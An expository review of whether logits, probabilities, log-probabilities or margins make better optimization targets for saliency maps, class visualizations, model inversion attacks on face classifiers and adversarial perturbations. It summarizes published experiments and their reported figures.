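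On ordinary networks, logits and probabilities tend to measure different things. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, replaced small patches of a photo with plausible alternatives and recorded how the logit and log-odds of each class changed. They used log-odds rather than raw probabilities, so saturation did not affect the comparison. For a photo of an elephant, the three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. Their logit maps looked much alike, because the same features support all three classes. The maps computed after the softmax differed, and showed that the ears distinguished the three classes.

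Both sets of maps are valid. The logit maps show what the network uses as evidence for a given kind of elephant. The maps made after the softmax show why one kind scored higher than the other two. They can leave out most of the elephant, because features such as the trunk support all three classes equally. Zintgraf and colleagues note that these maps also don't show whether a patch is evidence for the class or against the others.

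A theorem gives the exact relationship for Grad-CAM. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proved that, before the negative parts are dropped,

probability map of the target = p × Σ over rivals of pⱼ × (logit map of the target − logit map of class j)

where p is the target's probability and pⱼ that of rival j. This is the formula for the gradient of a probability, carried over from pixels to maps. For the textbook photo, the chicken's probability map is 0.145 times the difference between the chicken and cat maps, plus 0.069 times the difference between the chicken and dog maps. Whatever appears equally in every logit map cancels, including the corner that Lerma and Lucas introduced.

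Cai illustrates the benefit with a photo of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. When the target is the cat, the logit map also covers the dog, while the probability map covers only the cat. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had reported the same contrast with a method that uses no gradients. The method masks the photo with one channel at a time and weights each channel by the score of the masked photo. With logits as weights, the cat's map covered both animals, and after a softmax it covered only the cat. That result is harder to interpret because the published algorithm applies the softmax across channels instead of classes. If the experiment did too, the map improved because the softmax concentrated the weight on the few channels with the highest cat logits, without comparing the cat with the dog.

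Cai's formula also shows that a probability map fails when the network is nearly certain, because the weights p × pⱼ add up to p(1 − p), which approaches zero. For one photo of an axolotl, ResNet-18 gave the axolotl class a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit map marked the animal, but the probability map did not. This is saturation again, so a log-odds map should avoid it if it is computed directly from the logits.

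Cai's remedy is to add the log-probability to the logit and use the sum as the score. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, Cai measured how much the predicted class's probability fell when only the highlighted parts of a photo remained. A smaller fall is better in this test, and the average was 30.2% for logit maps, 32.6% for probability maps and 18.7% for the combined score. Cai also tested hiding the highlighted parts, where a larger fall is better, and the averages were 42.2%, 38.9% and 51.9% respectively. Logit maps did slightly better than probability maps, even though both tests measure a probability. The combined score's large lead may be partly due to its maps having at least a third more total intensity, since a map that keeps more of the photo tends to preserve more of the class's probability.

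### When the heatmap method matters more than the score

Some failures that seem to come from the logit are caused by the way a method makes its maps. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, studied layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a class's logit and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed. In photos of zebras and elephants together, the maps for "zebra" and "elephant" were almost identical, and each marked both animals.

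Gu, Yang and Tresp then made a second map by sharing the same total score equally among all the other classes, and subtracted it from the first. The zebra map now marked only zebras and the elephant map only elephants. They called this contrastive relevance propagation. They traced the original fault to the propagation rules, which let relevance flow only through neurons that were active for the photo. These are the same neurons whichever class one starts from. Another version of their method, which doesn't use the other classes, also separated the animals. It reverses the sign of the target's weights in the last layer and subtracts the resulting map. Both findings weaken the support that the first result gives to relative scores.

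They also covered the small patch around each map's highest point and measured how far the output for the correct class fell.

| Map | Fall on AlexNet | Fall on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary relevance propagation | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Minus the map for the other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Minus the map with reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

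Subtraction helped considerably on AlexNet, an early image classifier, but only a little on VGG16. Guided backpropagation, an older method that doesn't compare classes, found the most important patch on VGG16. So the experiments of Gu and colleagues show that a contrast can repair one method, but not that logits carry no information about which animal is which.

In all these tests, nobody knows for certain which pixels the network relied on. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* by retraining networks on data in which some images had an added pattern, the trigger, and a false label. Adding the trigger to an image then made the network predict that label, so a good heatmap for the label should highlight the trigger. The researchers measured how much of the trigger each heatmap highlighted,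 and whether the network still predicted the false label after they restored the original pixels in the highlighted areas.

Whether logits or probabilities worked better depended on the heatmap method. Grad-CAM and a related method removed the false label more reliably with probabilities. Methods that add up gradients along a path from a reference image to the photo did better with logits. Methods that use the gradient at the photo itself gave mixed results on this test but, like the path methods, found more of the trigger with logits. Lerma and Lucas had recommended nearly the opposite in their earlier paper, on theoretical grounds. They expected Grad-CAM to benefit from logits, because its gradients can vanish, and path methods to give more robust results with probabilities.

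Yang and colleagues found that the gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew, and they attribute this to the softmax spreading probability over more classes. But they compared only three datasets, and ImageNet, which has the most classes, also has much larger images than the other two, so image size could explain some of the effect. Their test also leaves out the situation in which probabilities showed their clearest advantage. The elephants' shared features supported three classes at once, but a trigger supports only one.

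## Class images compared by eye

Most people who make class images maximize the logit. Their reasons come largely from researchers' comments on how their own images looked, starting with a short remark by Simonyan and colleagues.

### Reports in favour of the logit

Simonyan and colleagues studied one network, trained on 1.2 million photos in 1,000 classes. They published images for several classes, all made by maximizing the logit minus a penalty on large pixel values. They also tried maximizing the probability, but found the results "not visually prominent", which they took to confirm their suspicion that the optimization could raise the probability by suppressing rival classes. They didn't publish those images.

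The remark is equally consistent with rival suppression and saturation. The search started from a blank image, where the probability's gradient with respect to the pixels may be about a thousand times smaller than the logit's. With the same penalty, the search could have ended at an image about a thousand times fainter, which wouldn't be visually prominent. Simonyan and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the penalty or the step size when they switched to the probability.

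Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, also maximized logits. They describe the layer they used as the output "just before the final softmax", but give no reason for choosing it and report no search that used probabilities. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* nevertheless cites both them and Simonyan and colleagues for the claim that maximizing the probability works poorly. Of the two groups, only Simonyan and colleagues reported that observation.

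Yosinski and colleagues varied the image prior. Between steps, their program could shrink all the pixel values, blur the image, and blank out pixels that were faint or contributed little to the score. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four by eye. For the class "gorilla", the four settings gave clearly different pictures with the same network and the same score, some dense with detail and others with only sparse outlines. They found that one could guess the class from a set of such images in nearly every case. They suggest that earlier attempts gave unrealistic images because the priors were too weak.

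In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that, in their experience, optimizing a class's logit gives images of better visual quality than optimizing its probability. They write that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to lower the logits of the other classes. They also tested another possible explanation, that the softmax is hard to optimize through, by trying a remedy from work on adversarial examples. The remedy replaces the raw probability with the log-probability, an equivalent objective computed by subtracting the LogSumExp (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits) from the class's logit. This seemed no better than optimizing the raw probability.

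If the new score was the log-probability, its failure counts against saturation near 0 as the cause, because a search stalled there should have started to move. But the result is weaker evidence if the search used Adam, a common optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. With Adam, a search on the raw probability behaves much like one on the log-probability, and neither has to stall near 0. The article gives the result in one sentence, so readers can't tell which case applies.

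### The case for the log-probability

In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the other classes' logits were the problem. They write out the gradients of the three scores and assess each one.

| Score | Verdict of Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Logit | Has worked well in practice, but is not quite the right quantity in theory |
| Probability | Has worked poorly, perhaps because its gradient vanishes as the probability approaches 0 |
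| Log-probability | Right in theory and well behaved in practice |

They used the log-probability in their experiments and recommend it for future work. Their 227 by 227 pixel images cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and many are close to photographs. The results show that a relative score can give excellent class images, but not that the log-probability beats the logit, because the verdicts rest on comparing formulas and earlier reports, and the new images also benefited from a much stronger prior.

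One part of the paper comes close to a matched comparison. DGN-AM, an earlier method from the same group, searched for the image-generator input code that gave the highest logit. Nguyen and colleagues repeated this search with the log-probability instead and say that they reproduced the original results. They also reproduced the method's main fault, that different starting points led to nearly the same picture. They changed some other settings too, and judged the match by eye. Still, if rival suppression were a serious problem for this kind of search, the switch to a relative score should have made the images visibly worse.

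Nguyen and colleagues also tried several priors, always with the log-probability as the objective, and the results depended heavily on the prior. The weakest version worked directly on pixels, using a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise from an image. The difference between the network's output and its input shows which way to change the image to make it more typical. This version modelled images poorly and moved slowly from one image to another. Searching over a generator's codes gave realistic images with little variety, and adding a simple prior on the codes barely improved them. The best version used the generator and the network that produces its codes together as the denoiser.

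This may reconcile the paper with *Feature Visualization*, which found no benefit from the LogSumExp. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that very strong regularization with a generative model fixes the problem with optimizing probabilities, whatever its cause, and that probabilities can then be a very principled objective.

### Why a strong prior makes probability a sound target

A classifier learns to label photos, so its probabilities are only reliable for images that resemble photos. Optimizing pixels directly soon produces images that no longer do. Restricting the search to the outputs of a good generator keeps the images realistic, and a realistic image usually has to show a ladybug to get a high probability for "ladybug".

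An informal observation by Yosinski and colleagues supports this. Their network often gave the correct class a probability near 1 on photos from the web. When they pointed a webcam at a person, with none of the 1,000 classes in view, no class had a high probability. An ordinary scene without the target therefore doesn't seem to suppress all 999 rivals by accident. The probabilities still varied noticeably with the camera's noise, so the network was sensitive to tiny changes even when no class was in view.

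The mathematics gives a more exact reason. By the rules of probability,

log p(image) + log p(class given image) = log p(image and class)

As in guided image generation, the right-hand side is the quantity to aim for. The logit equals the log-probability plus the LogSumExp, so putting the logit in place of the log-probability gives

log p(image) + logit = log p(image and class) + LogSumExp of all logits

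The extra LogSumExp term rises when any class's logit rises, so a search for a hartebeest also rewards features that hartebeests share with impalas. Any amount added to all the logits also enters the sum through this term. If the logits are log-densities, as in the interpretation Srinivas and Fleuret studied, the LogSumExp is the log-density of the image, up to a constant. The sum then counts the image's typicality twice and favours the most ordinary examples of the class.

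This argument depends on how good the prior is. Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a captioning network and searched for images to match a given caption. Many results were reasonable, but those for "people" and "giraffe", which were not categories in the generator's training set, were poor. Some images were unrecognizable even though the captioning network gave them high scores. So a relative score can still be misleading when the caption describes something the generator can't produce.

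### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

Training the classifier differently can also produce recognizable images from a relative score. Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training photo that most increases the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photo. A classifier trained this way is called robust.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a robust ResNet-50 to generate images. They drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photos of the target class, then took 60 gradient steps to reduce the cross-entropy loss for that class, which is the same as raising its log-probability. The image could move about 13 times as far from its starting point as images were perturbed in training, and they added no penalty, random transformation or generator. The randomly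 chosen results they showed were varied and recognizable.

The starting images already contained some of the class's typical colours, which must have helped. But Santurkar and colleagues also started from photos of other things, and the results again resembled the target class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that the same procedure on an ordinary classifier makes only imperceptible, meaningless changes to the image.

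*Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019), an essay on how people make and understand art, also writes the objective as maximizing the class probability. It reproduces Santurkar and colleagues' images for "dog", "bird" and "insect". Evans is surprised that they resemble animals, because the network had learned only to tell classes apart, and stripes alone are enough to tell a zebra from a horse. The resemblance may be partly because this network had only nine broad classes, including frogs, turtles and crabs, and almost any part of a dog helps to distinguish it from those.

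These images show that relative scores don't always give poor pictures. They also suggest how suppressing rival classes could depend on the classifier. On an ordinary network, a pattern too faint to notice may be enough to lower the rivals' logits. Adversarial training penalizes the network for responding to such patterns, so a search has to make visible changes to get the same effect. Santurkar and colleagues similarly describe robust training as a way to build a prior into the model. But they didn't compare cross-entropy with the logit, and the logit might have worked equally well.

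Scores for these images also need careful interpretation. The Inception Score rewards images that a second classifier labels confidently. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, while those from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, scored 233.1. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. The robust classifier did much worse on this measure, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, so the Inception Score overstates their quality.

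One experiment used a robust classifier, trained only on horses and zebras, to turn zebras into horses. The conversion failed with one version of the classifier, which appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, giving the search a shortcut. Optimizing the logit would probably have done no better, because in a two-class network one logit tends to rise as the other falls.

### What newer methods maximize

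Newer work on class images has mostly kept the logit as the objective and improved the prior. Fel and colleagues maximized logits with their method MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency in the image at its average across natural images. They tested which parts of MACO mattered by removing them one after another on the image classifier FlexiViT. They did the same with the older method from *Feature Visualization*, which they call Fourier. In the table, distance is how far the images are from real photos of the class in the network's internal activations. Lower is better for both distance and FID.

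| Version | Distance | FID | Logit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without random crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without added noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without random transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The two versions with the highest logits have the worst distances and FIDs. A high absolute score therefore doesn't guarantee a good image, just as a 99.99% probability didn't for the unrecognizable images from 2014. Fel and colleagues report only the target logit, so part of its increase could also come from a rise shared by all the logits.

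VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, avoids the choice of score. It takes about 50 photos of a class, records how strongly each channel of the network responds to them, and searches for an image that produces the same distribution of responses. A pattern repeated all over the image produces too many strong responses, so the search avoids it unless real photos contain it too.

They also ran several methods on ResNet-50, making three images for each of the 1,000 classes. They checked how often ResNet-50 itself assigned an image to the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, did so. Görgün and colleagues report these results:

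| Method | Assigned to the class by ResNet-50 | Assigned to the class by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, one image at a time | 100% | 4.7% |
| DeepInversion, 64 images together | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photos | not given | 69.1% |

Fourier and MACO maximize the activation for the class, but ResNet-50 usually assigned their images to another class. For a MACO image of a Maltese dog, the two most probable classes were silky terrier, another small long-haired dog, at 41%, and coral reef at 20%. This is a known weakness of an absolute score, which does not prevent the activations for other classes from rising too. DeepInversion instead optimizes an image to match a chosen prediction. ResNet-50 always labeled its images correctly, but CLIP recognized fewer than 5% of those made one at a time. Making 64 images together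 raised that share to 30%, and ResNet-50 still labeled them all correctly.

The methods in this table differ in much more than their scores, and the results vary widely even for MACO alone. When Görgün and colleagues increased the image size from 224 to 1,024 pixels, ResNet-50's agreement fell from 29.4% to 2.1%. Fel and colleagues found that six other classifiers recognized between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made from a related network, ResNetV2. Differences this large between two groups using the same method could easily hide the effect of changing the score.

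The logit is still used in 2026 when nobody needs to look at the image. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) uses it in federated learning, where many participants each train a model on their own data and share only the model. To estimate how much a participant's model learned about a class from that data, the method searches for the input that maximizes the class's logit minus the same penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used. It treats the resulting value as evidence that the model was trained on enough examples. An absolute score makes sense here because the question concerns one class, but comparing raw values between models is risky because logits have no fixed zero.

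### What looking at images can establish

Simonyan and colleagues reported what they saw in one network, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described their general experience. Neither report used raters who didn't know which score had produced which image. The reports also don't give the logits of the target class and its rivals during the search, so the cause of even a clear difference in image quality would be unknown.

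Tuning may also have favoured the logit. Yosinski and colleagues chose their settings while maximizing logits, and their search through 300 combinations shows how much the settings affect the result. Someone who maximizes the probability with those same settings should expect worse images, even if the probability could do equally well with its own settings. A fair test would tune the settings separately for each score, using the same network, prior and starting images.

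Fel and colleagues showed 174 people two copies of a photo, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy the network would favour for a given class. Some participants also saw MACO images for that class, others saw Fourier images, and a control group saw a blank space. The odds of a correct answer were about 2 to 2.5 times higher with MACO images than with none. Fourier images gave no significant improvement over having no image, although they also came from maximizing the logit. The experiment compared priors, but the same design could be used to compare the logit with the log-probability.

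A control group matters in such studies because people may choose correctly without seeing any images. Görgün and colleagues ran a similar test with 42 people and four classes. Participants chose correctly 90% of the time with Fourier images and 100% with VITAL, but the paper gives no figure for people who saw no images. In a pilot by Fel and colleagues, in which the covered part often fell on the background, people who saw no images were right in 83% of trials.

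Even a picture that everyone finds clear can give a false idea of the network. Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, built networks whose visualizations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks process ordinary photos. Fel and colleagues warn that a network may rely on something no natural image of the class would show, and a method that always produces natural-looking images would then hide it.

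## Measured tests: reconstructing training faces and perturbing images

Reconstructions of training photos are easier to check than class images, which have no correct version and can only be judged by eye. In model inversion, a researcher takes a classifier trained on private photos, usually of faces, and searches for an image that the classifier labels as one particular person. The researcher then compares the result with real photos of that person, which the search never used. The aim is to find out how much can be learned from a network about the people in its training data.

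### How researchers measure a reconstruction

Most of these experiments use CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photos of 10,177 celebrities. Researchers usually train the classifier under attack on about 30,000 photos of 1,000 people, and train an image generator on photos of other people. The search adjusts the generator's input code, so it amounts to class visualization with a strong image prior.

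Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a second classifier, trained on the same private photos, assigns to the right person. Random guessing among 1,000 people would score 0.1%. Researchers use a second classifier because quirks of the first can give an image a high score even if it resembles nobody. They also report feature distance, the distance between a reconstruction and the nearest private photo of that person, usually measured in the second classifier's internal activations.

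### Replacing cross-entropy with the logit

Three leading attacks, GMI, KEDMI and VMI, all minimized the cross-entropy loss for the target person, which means maximizing the log-probability. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, argued that this was the wrong score. (The first author is a different Nguyen from the one who worked on *Plug & Play Generative Networks*.)

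Their argument concerns the classifier's last layer, which computes a logit for each person as a weighted sum of the activations below it, called features. Each person has a separate set of weights. The cross-entropy for Simon falls when the features fit Simon's weights better, but also when they fit Peter's and David's weights worse, because either change helps to tell Simon from the other two. A reconstruction of Simon, however, should have features close to those of his own photos, and Simon's weights roughly represent those features. Nguyen and colleagues therefore proposed maximizing Simon's logit.

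A search can also exploit a bare logit, because the logit is a product of features and weights and rises if the features simply get larger. The new loss therefore includes a penalty on the distance between the image's features and those of typical faces, estimated from 5,000 photos of other people.

These are the results for two of the classifiers they attacked, VGG16 and a 152-layer network called IR152:

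| Attack and classifier | Accuracy with cross-entropy | Accuracy with the new loss | Distance with cross-entropy | Distance with the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI, IR152 | 30.60% | 78.53% | 1,609 | 1,290 |
| KEDMI, IR152 | 80.53% | 92.47% | 1,247 | 1,169 |
| GMI, VGG16 | 19.07% | 69.67% | 1,716 | 1,364 |
| KEDMI, VGG16 | 74.00% | 89.07% | 1,290 | 1,218 |

VMI also improved, from 59.96% to 68.34% on a different classifier. In a harder test, with the generator trained on a separate collection of faces, KEDMI's accuracy on IR152 still rose from 52.87% to 67.73%.

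The size of the gain matters because a privacy test with a weak objective can make a network look safer than it is. Nguyen and colleagues attacked a version of VGG16 trained with a defence against model inversion. GMI reached only 5.20% with cross-entropy but 55.80% with the new loss, far more than cross-entropy had achieved on the undefended network.

These results show that the new loss works better, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation. To support the explanation, Nguyen and colleagues plotted the features of reconstructions and private photos for three randomly chosen people. With cross-entropy, KEDMI's reconstructions lay apart from the private photos for two of the three people, and with the new loss they lay close to them for all three. But the features came from the second classifier, not the one under attack, where any suppression of rivals would have happened. The plots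 also don't show the rivals' logits.

The second classifier ranked the right person among its top five out of 1,000 for 98.00% of KEDMI's cross-entropy images, and the new loss raised this only to 98.67%. So the search had usually found the right sort of face but fallen short of the exact person. This fits the search stopping too early, though it doesn't rule out some rival suppression. Rival suppression could have played a larger part in GMI, whose top-five accuracy rose from 55.67% to 93.00%.

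Realism didn't always improve with accuracy. On IR152, FID (lower is better) improved from 57.1 to 48.9 for GMI but worsened from 28.1 to 39.0 for KEDMI and from 16.8 to 25.4 for VMI. One plausible reason is that the logit objective keeps changing the image at full strength after the cross-entropy gradient would have faded, so the prior has less influence over the final image.

### How much the feature penalty contributes

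The new loss replaces cross-entropy's log-probability with the logit and adds a penalty on the features. The supplement separates these two changes by varying the penalty's weight for KEDMI on IR152.

| Loss | Accuracy | Distance to private photos |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80.53% | 1,247 |
| Logit, no penalty | 90.33% | 1,198 |
| Logit, penalty weight 0.5 | 89.53% | 1,175 |
| Logit, penalty weight 1 | 92.47% | 1,169 |
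| Logit, penalty weight 2 | 91.87% | 1,126 |
| Logit, penalty weight 10 | 85.80% | 1,111 |

The bare logit accounts for 9.8 of the 11.9 percentage points gained at weight 1, so the penalty contributes little to the improvement in accuracy. The penalty matters more for the distance, where the bare logit gives about three fifths of the reduction. The generator probably kept the features from growing very large, which would explain why the bare logit did so well. A search over raw pixels might need the penalty more.

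At weight 10 the reconstructions are closest to the private photos, but accuracy is lower than with the bare logit. An image can therefore move closer to a person's photos while becoming harder to distinguish from images of other people. The reverse happened with VMI on handwritten digits, where the new loss raised accuracy from 94.60% to 98.60% but also increased the distance from 68.5 to 88.1.

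Nguyen and colleagues ran this check only for KEDMI, where the gain was modest. GMI's accuracy on IR152 rose by 48 points, but it is unknown how much of that came from the penalty.

### When the second classifier and people disagree

Attack accuracy is itself a relative measure, because it depends on whether the intended person gets a higher logit than the other 999. A poor likeness can pass this test if it resembles everyone else even less. The feature distance doesn't have this fault, but it is usually computed with the same second classifier, so that network's errors can affect both measures.

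Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, warn that accuracy depends heavily on how similar the second classifier is to the one under attack. Their attack uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. An earlier attack, PLG-MI, had higher accuracy, at 97.47% against 93.47%. But when paid raters saw one face from each method next to real photos of the person, they chose the diffusion model's face as the better likeness 73% of the time.

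The same study also compared faces from the generator before and after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it using the classifier under attack. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 75.87% to 93.47%, but raters chose the fine-tuned version as the better likeness only 47% of the time. They also found it less realistic. Li and colleagues think raters tend to favour the more realistic face even when asked about likeness, so these judgements aren't a pure measure of likeness either.

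Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found larger disagreements in *MIBench*, a benchmark of model inversion attacks and defences. They showed 160 participants five private photos of a person with reconstructions from different attacks, and asked them to pick the three most similar reconstructions. The table gives the share of each attack's images that participants picked. LOMMA is Nguyen and colleagues' full method, which combines the new loss with extra networks.

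| Attack | Score maximized | Attack accuracy | Picked by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOMMA with GMI | Logit | 73.5% | 7.4% |
| Mirror | Log-probability | 34.8% | 49.3% |
| PLG-MI | Margin | 92.6% | 32.6% |
| PPA | Poincaré | 91.3% | 56.4% |

Participants picked Mirror's images almost seven times as often as LOMMA's, although Mirror had less than half of LOMMA's accuracy. Generator quality probably explains most of these choices, because Mirror and PPA use StyleGAN generators, which produce far more realistic faces than the generators used in the other two attacks. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer images made with the log-probability.

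Qiu and colleagues also measured distances with FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on a separate collection of photos. LOMMA's images were slightly closer to the real people than Mirror's, at 0.953 against 1.049, so even the distances from an independent network conflicted with the participants' judgments. The safest evidence for comparing scores comes from experiments that keep the generator fixed and report several measures.

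### The margin test on faces

Nguyen and colleagues' results can't show whether cross-entropy did worse because it saturates or because it rewards lowering rival classes' scores. Experiments with a margin help separate these explanations, because a margin is also relative but doesn't saturate.

In *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, which introduced PLG-MI, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) blamed saturation. PLG-MI replaces cross-entropy with the margin over the strongest rival, and trains the generator on public photos sorted by which private person the classifier finds most similar. To isolate the effect of the score, Yuan and colleagues also changed only the score used in the final search and recorded the search's progress for 100 people from CelebA.

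Under cross-entropy, the gradient quickly fell to almost zero and the target's logit levelled off, while under the margin the logit kept rising and ended higher. The margin also gave higher attack accuracy, especially when the public photos differed most from the private ones.

This is the most direct evidence that saturation was an obstacle. A margin rewards lowering the other classes' logits, just as cross-entropy does, yet the search with the margin raised the target's logit further. Yuan and colleagues didn't plot the other classes' logits, so part of the rise could have been common to all classes. The higher accuracy on a second classifier makes it unlikely that a common rise accounts for the whole increase.

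Without saturation, however, the search can keep raising the score even as the image becomes less realistic. Li and colleagues followed PLG-MI's search and found that the generator's input codes drifted away from the range on which the generator had trained, while the faces gradually deteriorated.

Other experiments also compare the Poincaré loss. This score divides every logit by the sum of the absolute values of all the logits, then measures how far the result is from 1 for the target and 0 for every other class, in a curved geometry where distances grow towards the edge. In the textbook photo, the logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 give chicken a share of 2.2/3.5, or 0.63. This share is relative, since lowering the cat logit from 1.0 towards 0 increases it. But lowering the cat logit below 0 reduces the share again, so the score rewards lowering a rival's logit only until that logit reaches 0. The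 score also lacks shift invariance, because adding 5 to every logit lowers chicken's share to 0.39 without changing any probability.

Qiu and colleagues compared four scores using PPA, a StyleGAN-based attack, on a classifier trained to recognize 530 people. They repeated the comparison with Nguyen and colleagues' extra networks, three classifiers trained on public photos to imitate the one under attack. In *Breaking the Black-Box*, Liu, Jiang and Lin (2024) compared three scores in an attack that uses no gradients, and Li and colleagues compared two in their diffusion attack. Each row of the table covers one attack run with different scores.

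| Experiment | Cross-entropy | Margin | Logit | Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 76.9% | 81.2% | 88.6% | 91.3% |
| The same, with three extra networks | 94.6% | 91.8% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 62.8% | 71.5% | not tested | 77.9% |
| Li and colleagues | 88.7% | 91.2% | not tested | not tested |

Without the extra networks, the margin beats cross-entropy every time, as it did for Yuan and colleagues. But only Qiu and colleagues compared the margin directly with the logit, and in their tests the margin recovers just 4.3 of the 11.7 points that separate cross-entropy from the logit. The FaceNet distances show a similar pattern, at 0.901 for cross-entropy, 0.871 for the margin and 0.806 for the logit. If saturation were the only problem, the margin should have done about as well as the logit.

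Rival suppression could explain the remaining gap. The margin also compares the target with only one rival at a time, so the search can change direction abruptly when a different person becomes the strongest rival. Li and colleagues tried to fix this by comparing the target with the 20 strongest rivals. Together with a feature penalty, this raised accuracy from 91.20% to 93.47% and brought the faces closer to the private photos. They report that the penalty alone slightly lowers accuracy, so the extra rivals must have produced the gain.

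Taking more rivals into account therefore helped up to a point, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any comparison with rivals is harmful. With 30 or 40 rivals, accuracy rose further but the FID got worse. Li and colleagues concluded that the images were acquiring meaningless features that suited the classifier under attack. Rival suppression could produce this pattern, but so could any other kind of overfitting to one network.

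The Poincaré loss did best in two of the experiments, so a relative score can beat the logit. There is reason for some caution, because PPA's designers chose the Poincaré loss for their attack, and the attack's other settings may suit that score. Yuan and colleagues, using their own attack, found that the margin worked better than the Poincaré loss.

### Two results that saturation doesn't easily explain

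Liu and colleagues' experiment is unusual because shrinking gradients can't have affected it. Their search uses CMA-ES, which scores and ranks a batch of input codes, then draws the next batch from around the best ones. Only the ranking matters, so an almost flat score works as well as a steep one, as long as the candidates' scores remain numerically distinct. Even so, the margin beat cross-entropy by almost nine points.

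Both scores are relative, so the difference between absolute and relative objectives can't explain this either. The two scores can rank images differently because cross-entropy depends on every rival class, while the margin depends only on the strongest. Rounding may also have mattered, since candidates with a probability very close to 1 can have identical cross-entropies. Liu and colleagues didn't test the logit, which would have shown whether an absolute score does even better when gradients aren't used.

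Qiu and colleagues recommend the logit for searches of this kind, but in their experiment the extra networks raised cross-entropy's accuracy from 76.9% to 94.6%, 0.1 points above the logit's. The logit kept a small advantage in FaceNet distance, at 0.764 against 0.785.

Nguyen and colleagues added the extra networks to prevent what they call overfitting. In a test of 1,500 KEDMI reconstructions, 26.7% had low cross-entropy on the network under attack but high cross-entropy on another classifier. If an image lowers the rivals' logits through a quirk of one network, its score improves little on the other three, which don't share the quirk. This would explain why cross-entropy improved so much. But the combined score also takes longer to saturate, because it levels off only once all four networks are confident, so the result fits both explanations.

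Extra networks also don't always close the gap between cross-entropy and the logit. In Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments on IR152, KEDMI with extra networks reached 84.73% with cross-entropy and 92.93% with the logit, while GMI with extra networks reached 61.20% and 82.40%. But the number of networks can matter more than the choice of score. On a third classifier, GMI reached 74.13% with cross-entropy and extra networks, compared with 61.67% with the logit and one network.

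### Changing a photo's label

Targeted perturbation is much less demanding than reconstruction because the altered photo only has to get the chosen wrong label. The network picks the label with the highest logit, so a relative score measures exactly what the attacker wants, and lowering the other labels' logits is a legitimate way to succeed.

Margins have long been used to perturb images, and Yuan and colleagues took theirs from this field, citing Carlini and Wagner. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives by how small a change to the image each one needed, and chose a margin between logits. They attributed the poor results of some alternatives to the difficulty of balancing the objective against the penalty on the size of the change. When the size of an objective's gradient varies greatly during the search, no single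 penalty weight works throughout.

A plain margin still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein, who had found that cross-entropy gradients vanish when a classifier is very confident, proposed dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the textbook photo, this gives (2.2 − 1.0)/(2.2 − 0.3), or 0.63. Multiplying every logit by 10 or adding 5 to each doesn't change this value, so a network can no longer appear robust just because its logits are large.

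The logit works well when the altered photo also has to fool a different classifier. Zhao, Liu and Larson recommended it for this purpose in *On Success and Simplicity* (2021) because its gradient, unlike cross-entropy's, did not fade during long searches. But the follow-up to Weng and colleagues' work beat the plain logit with a score that still compared the target class with the other classes, so the logit's advantage over cross-entropy here came mainly from its steady gradient.

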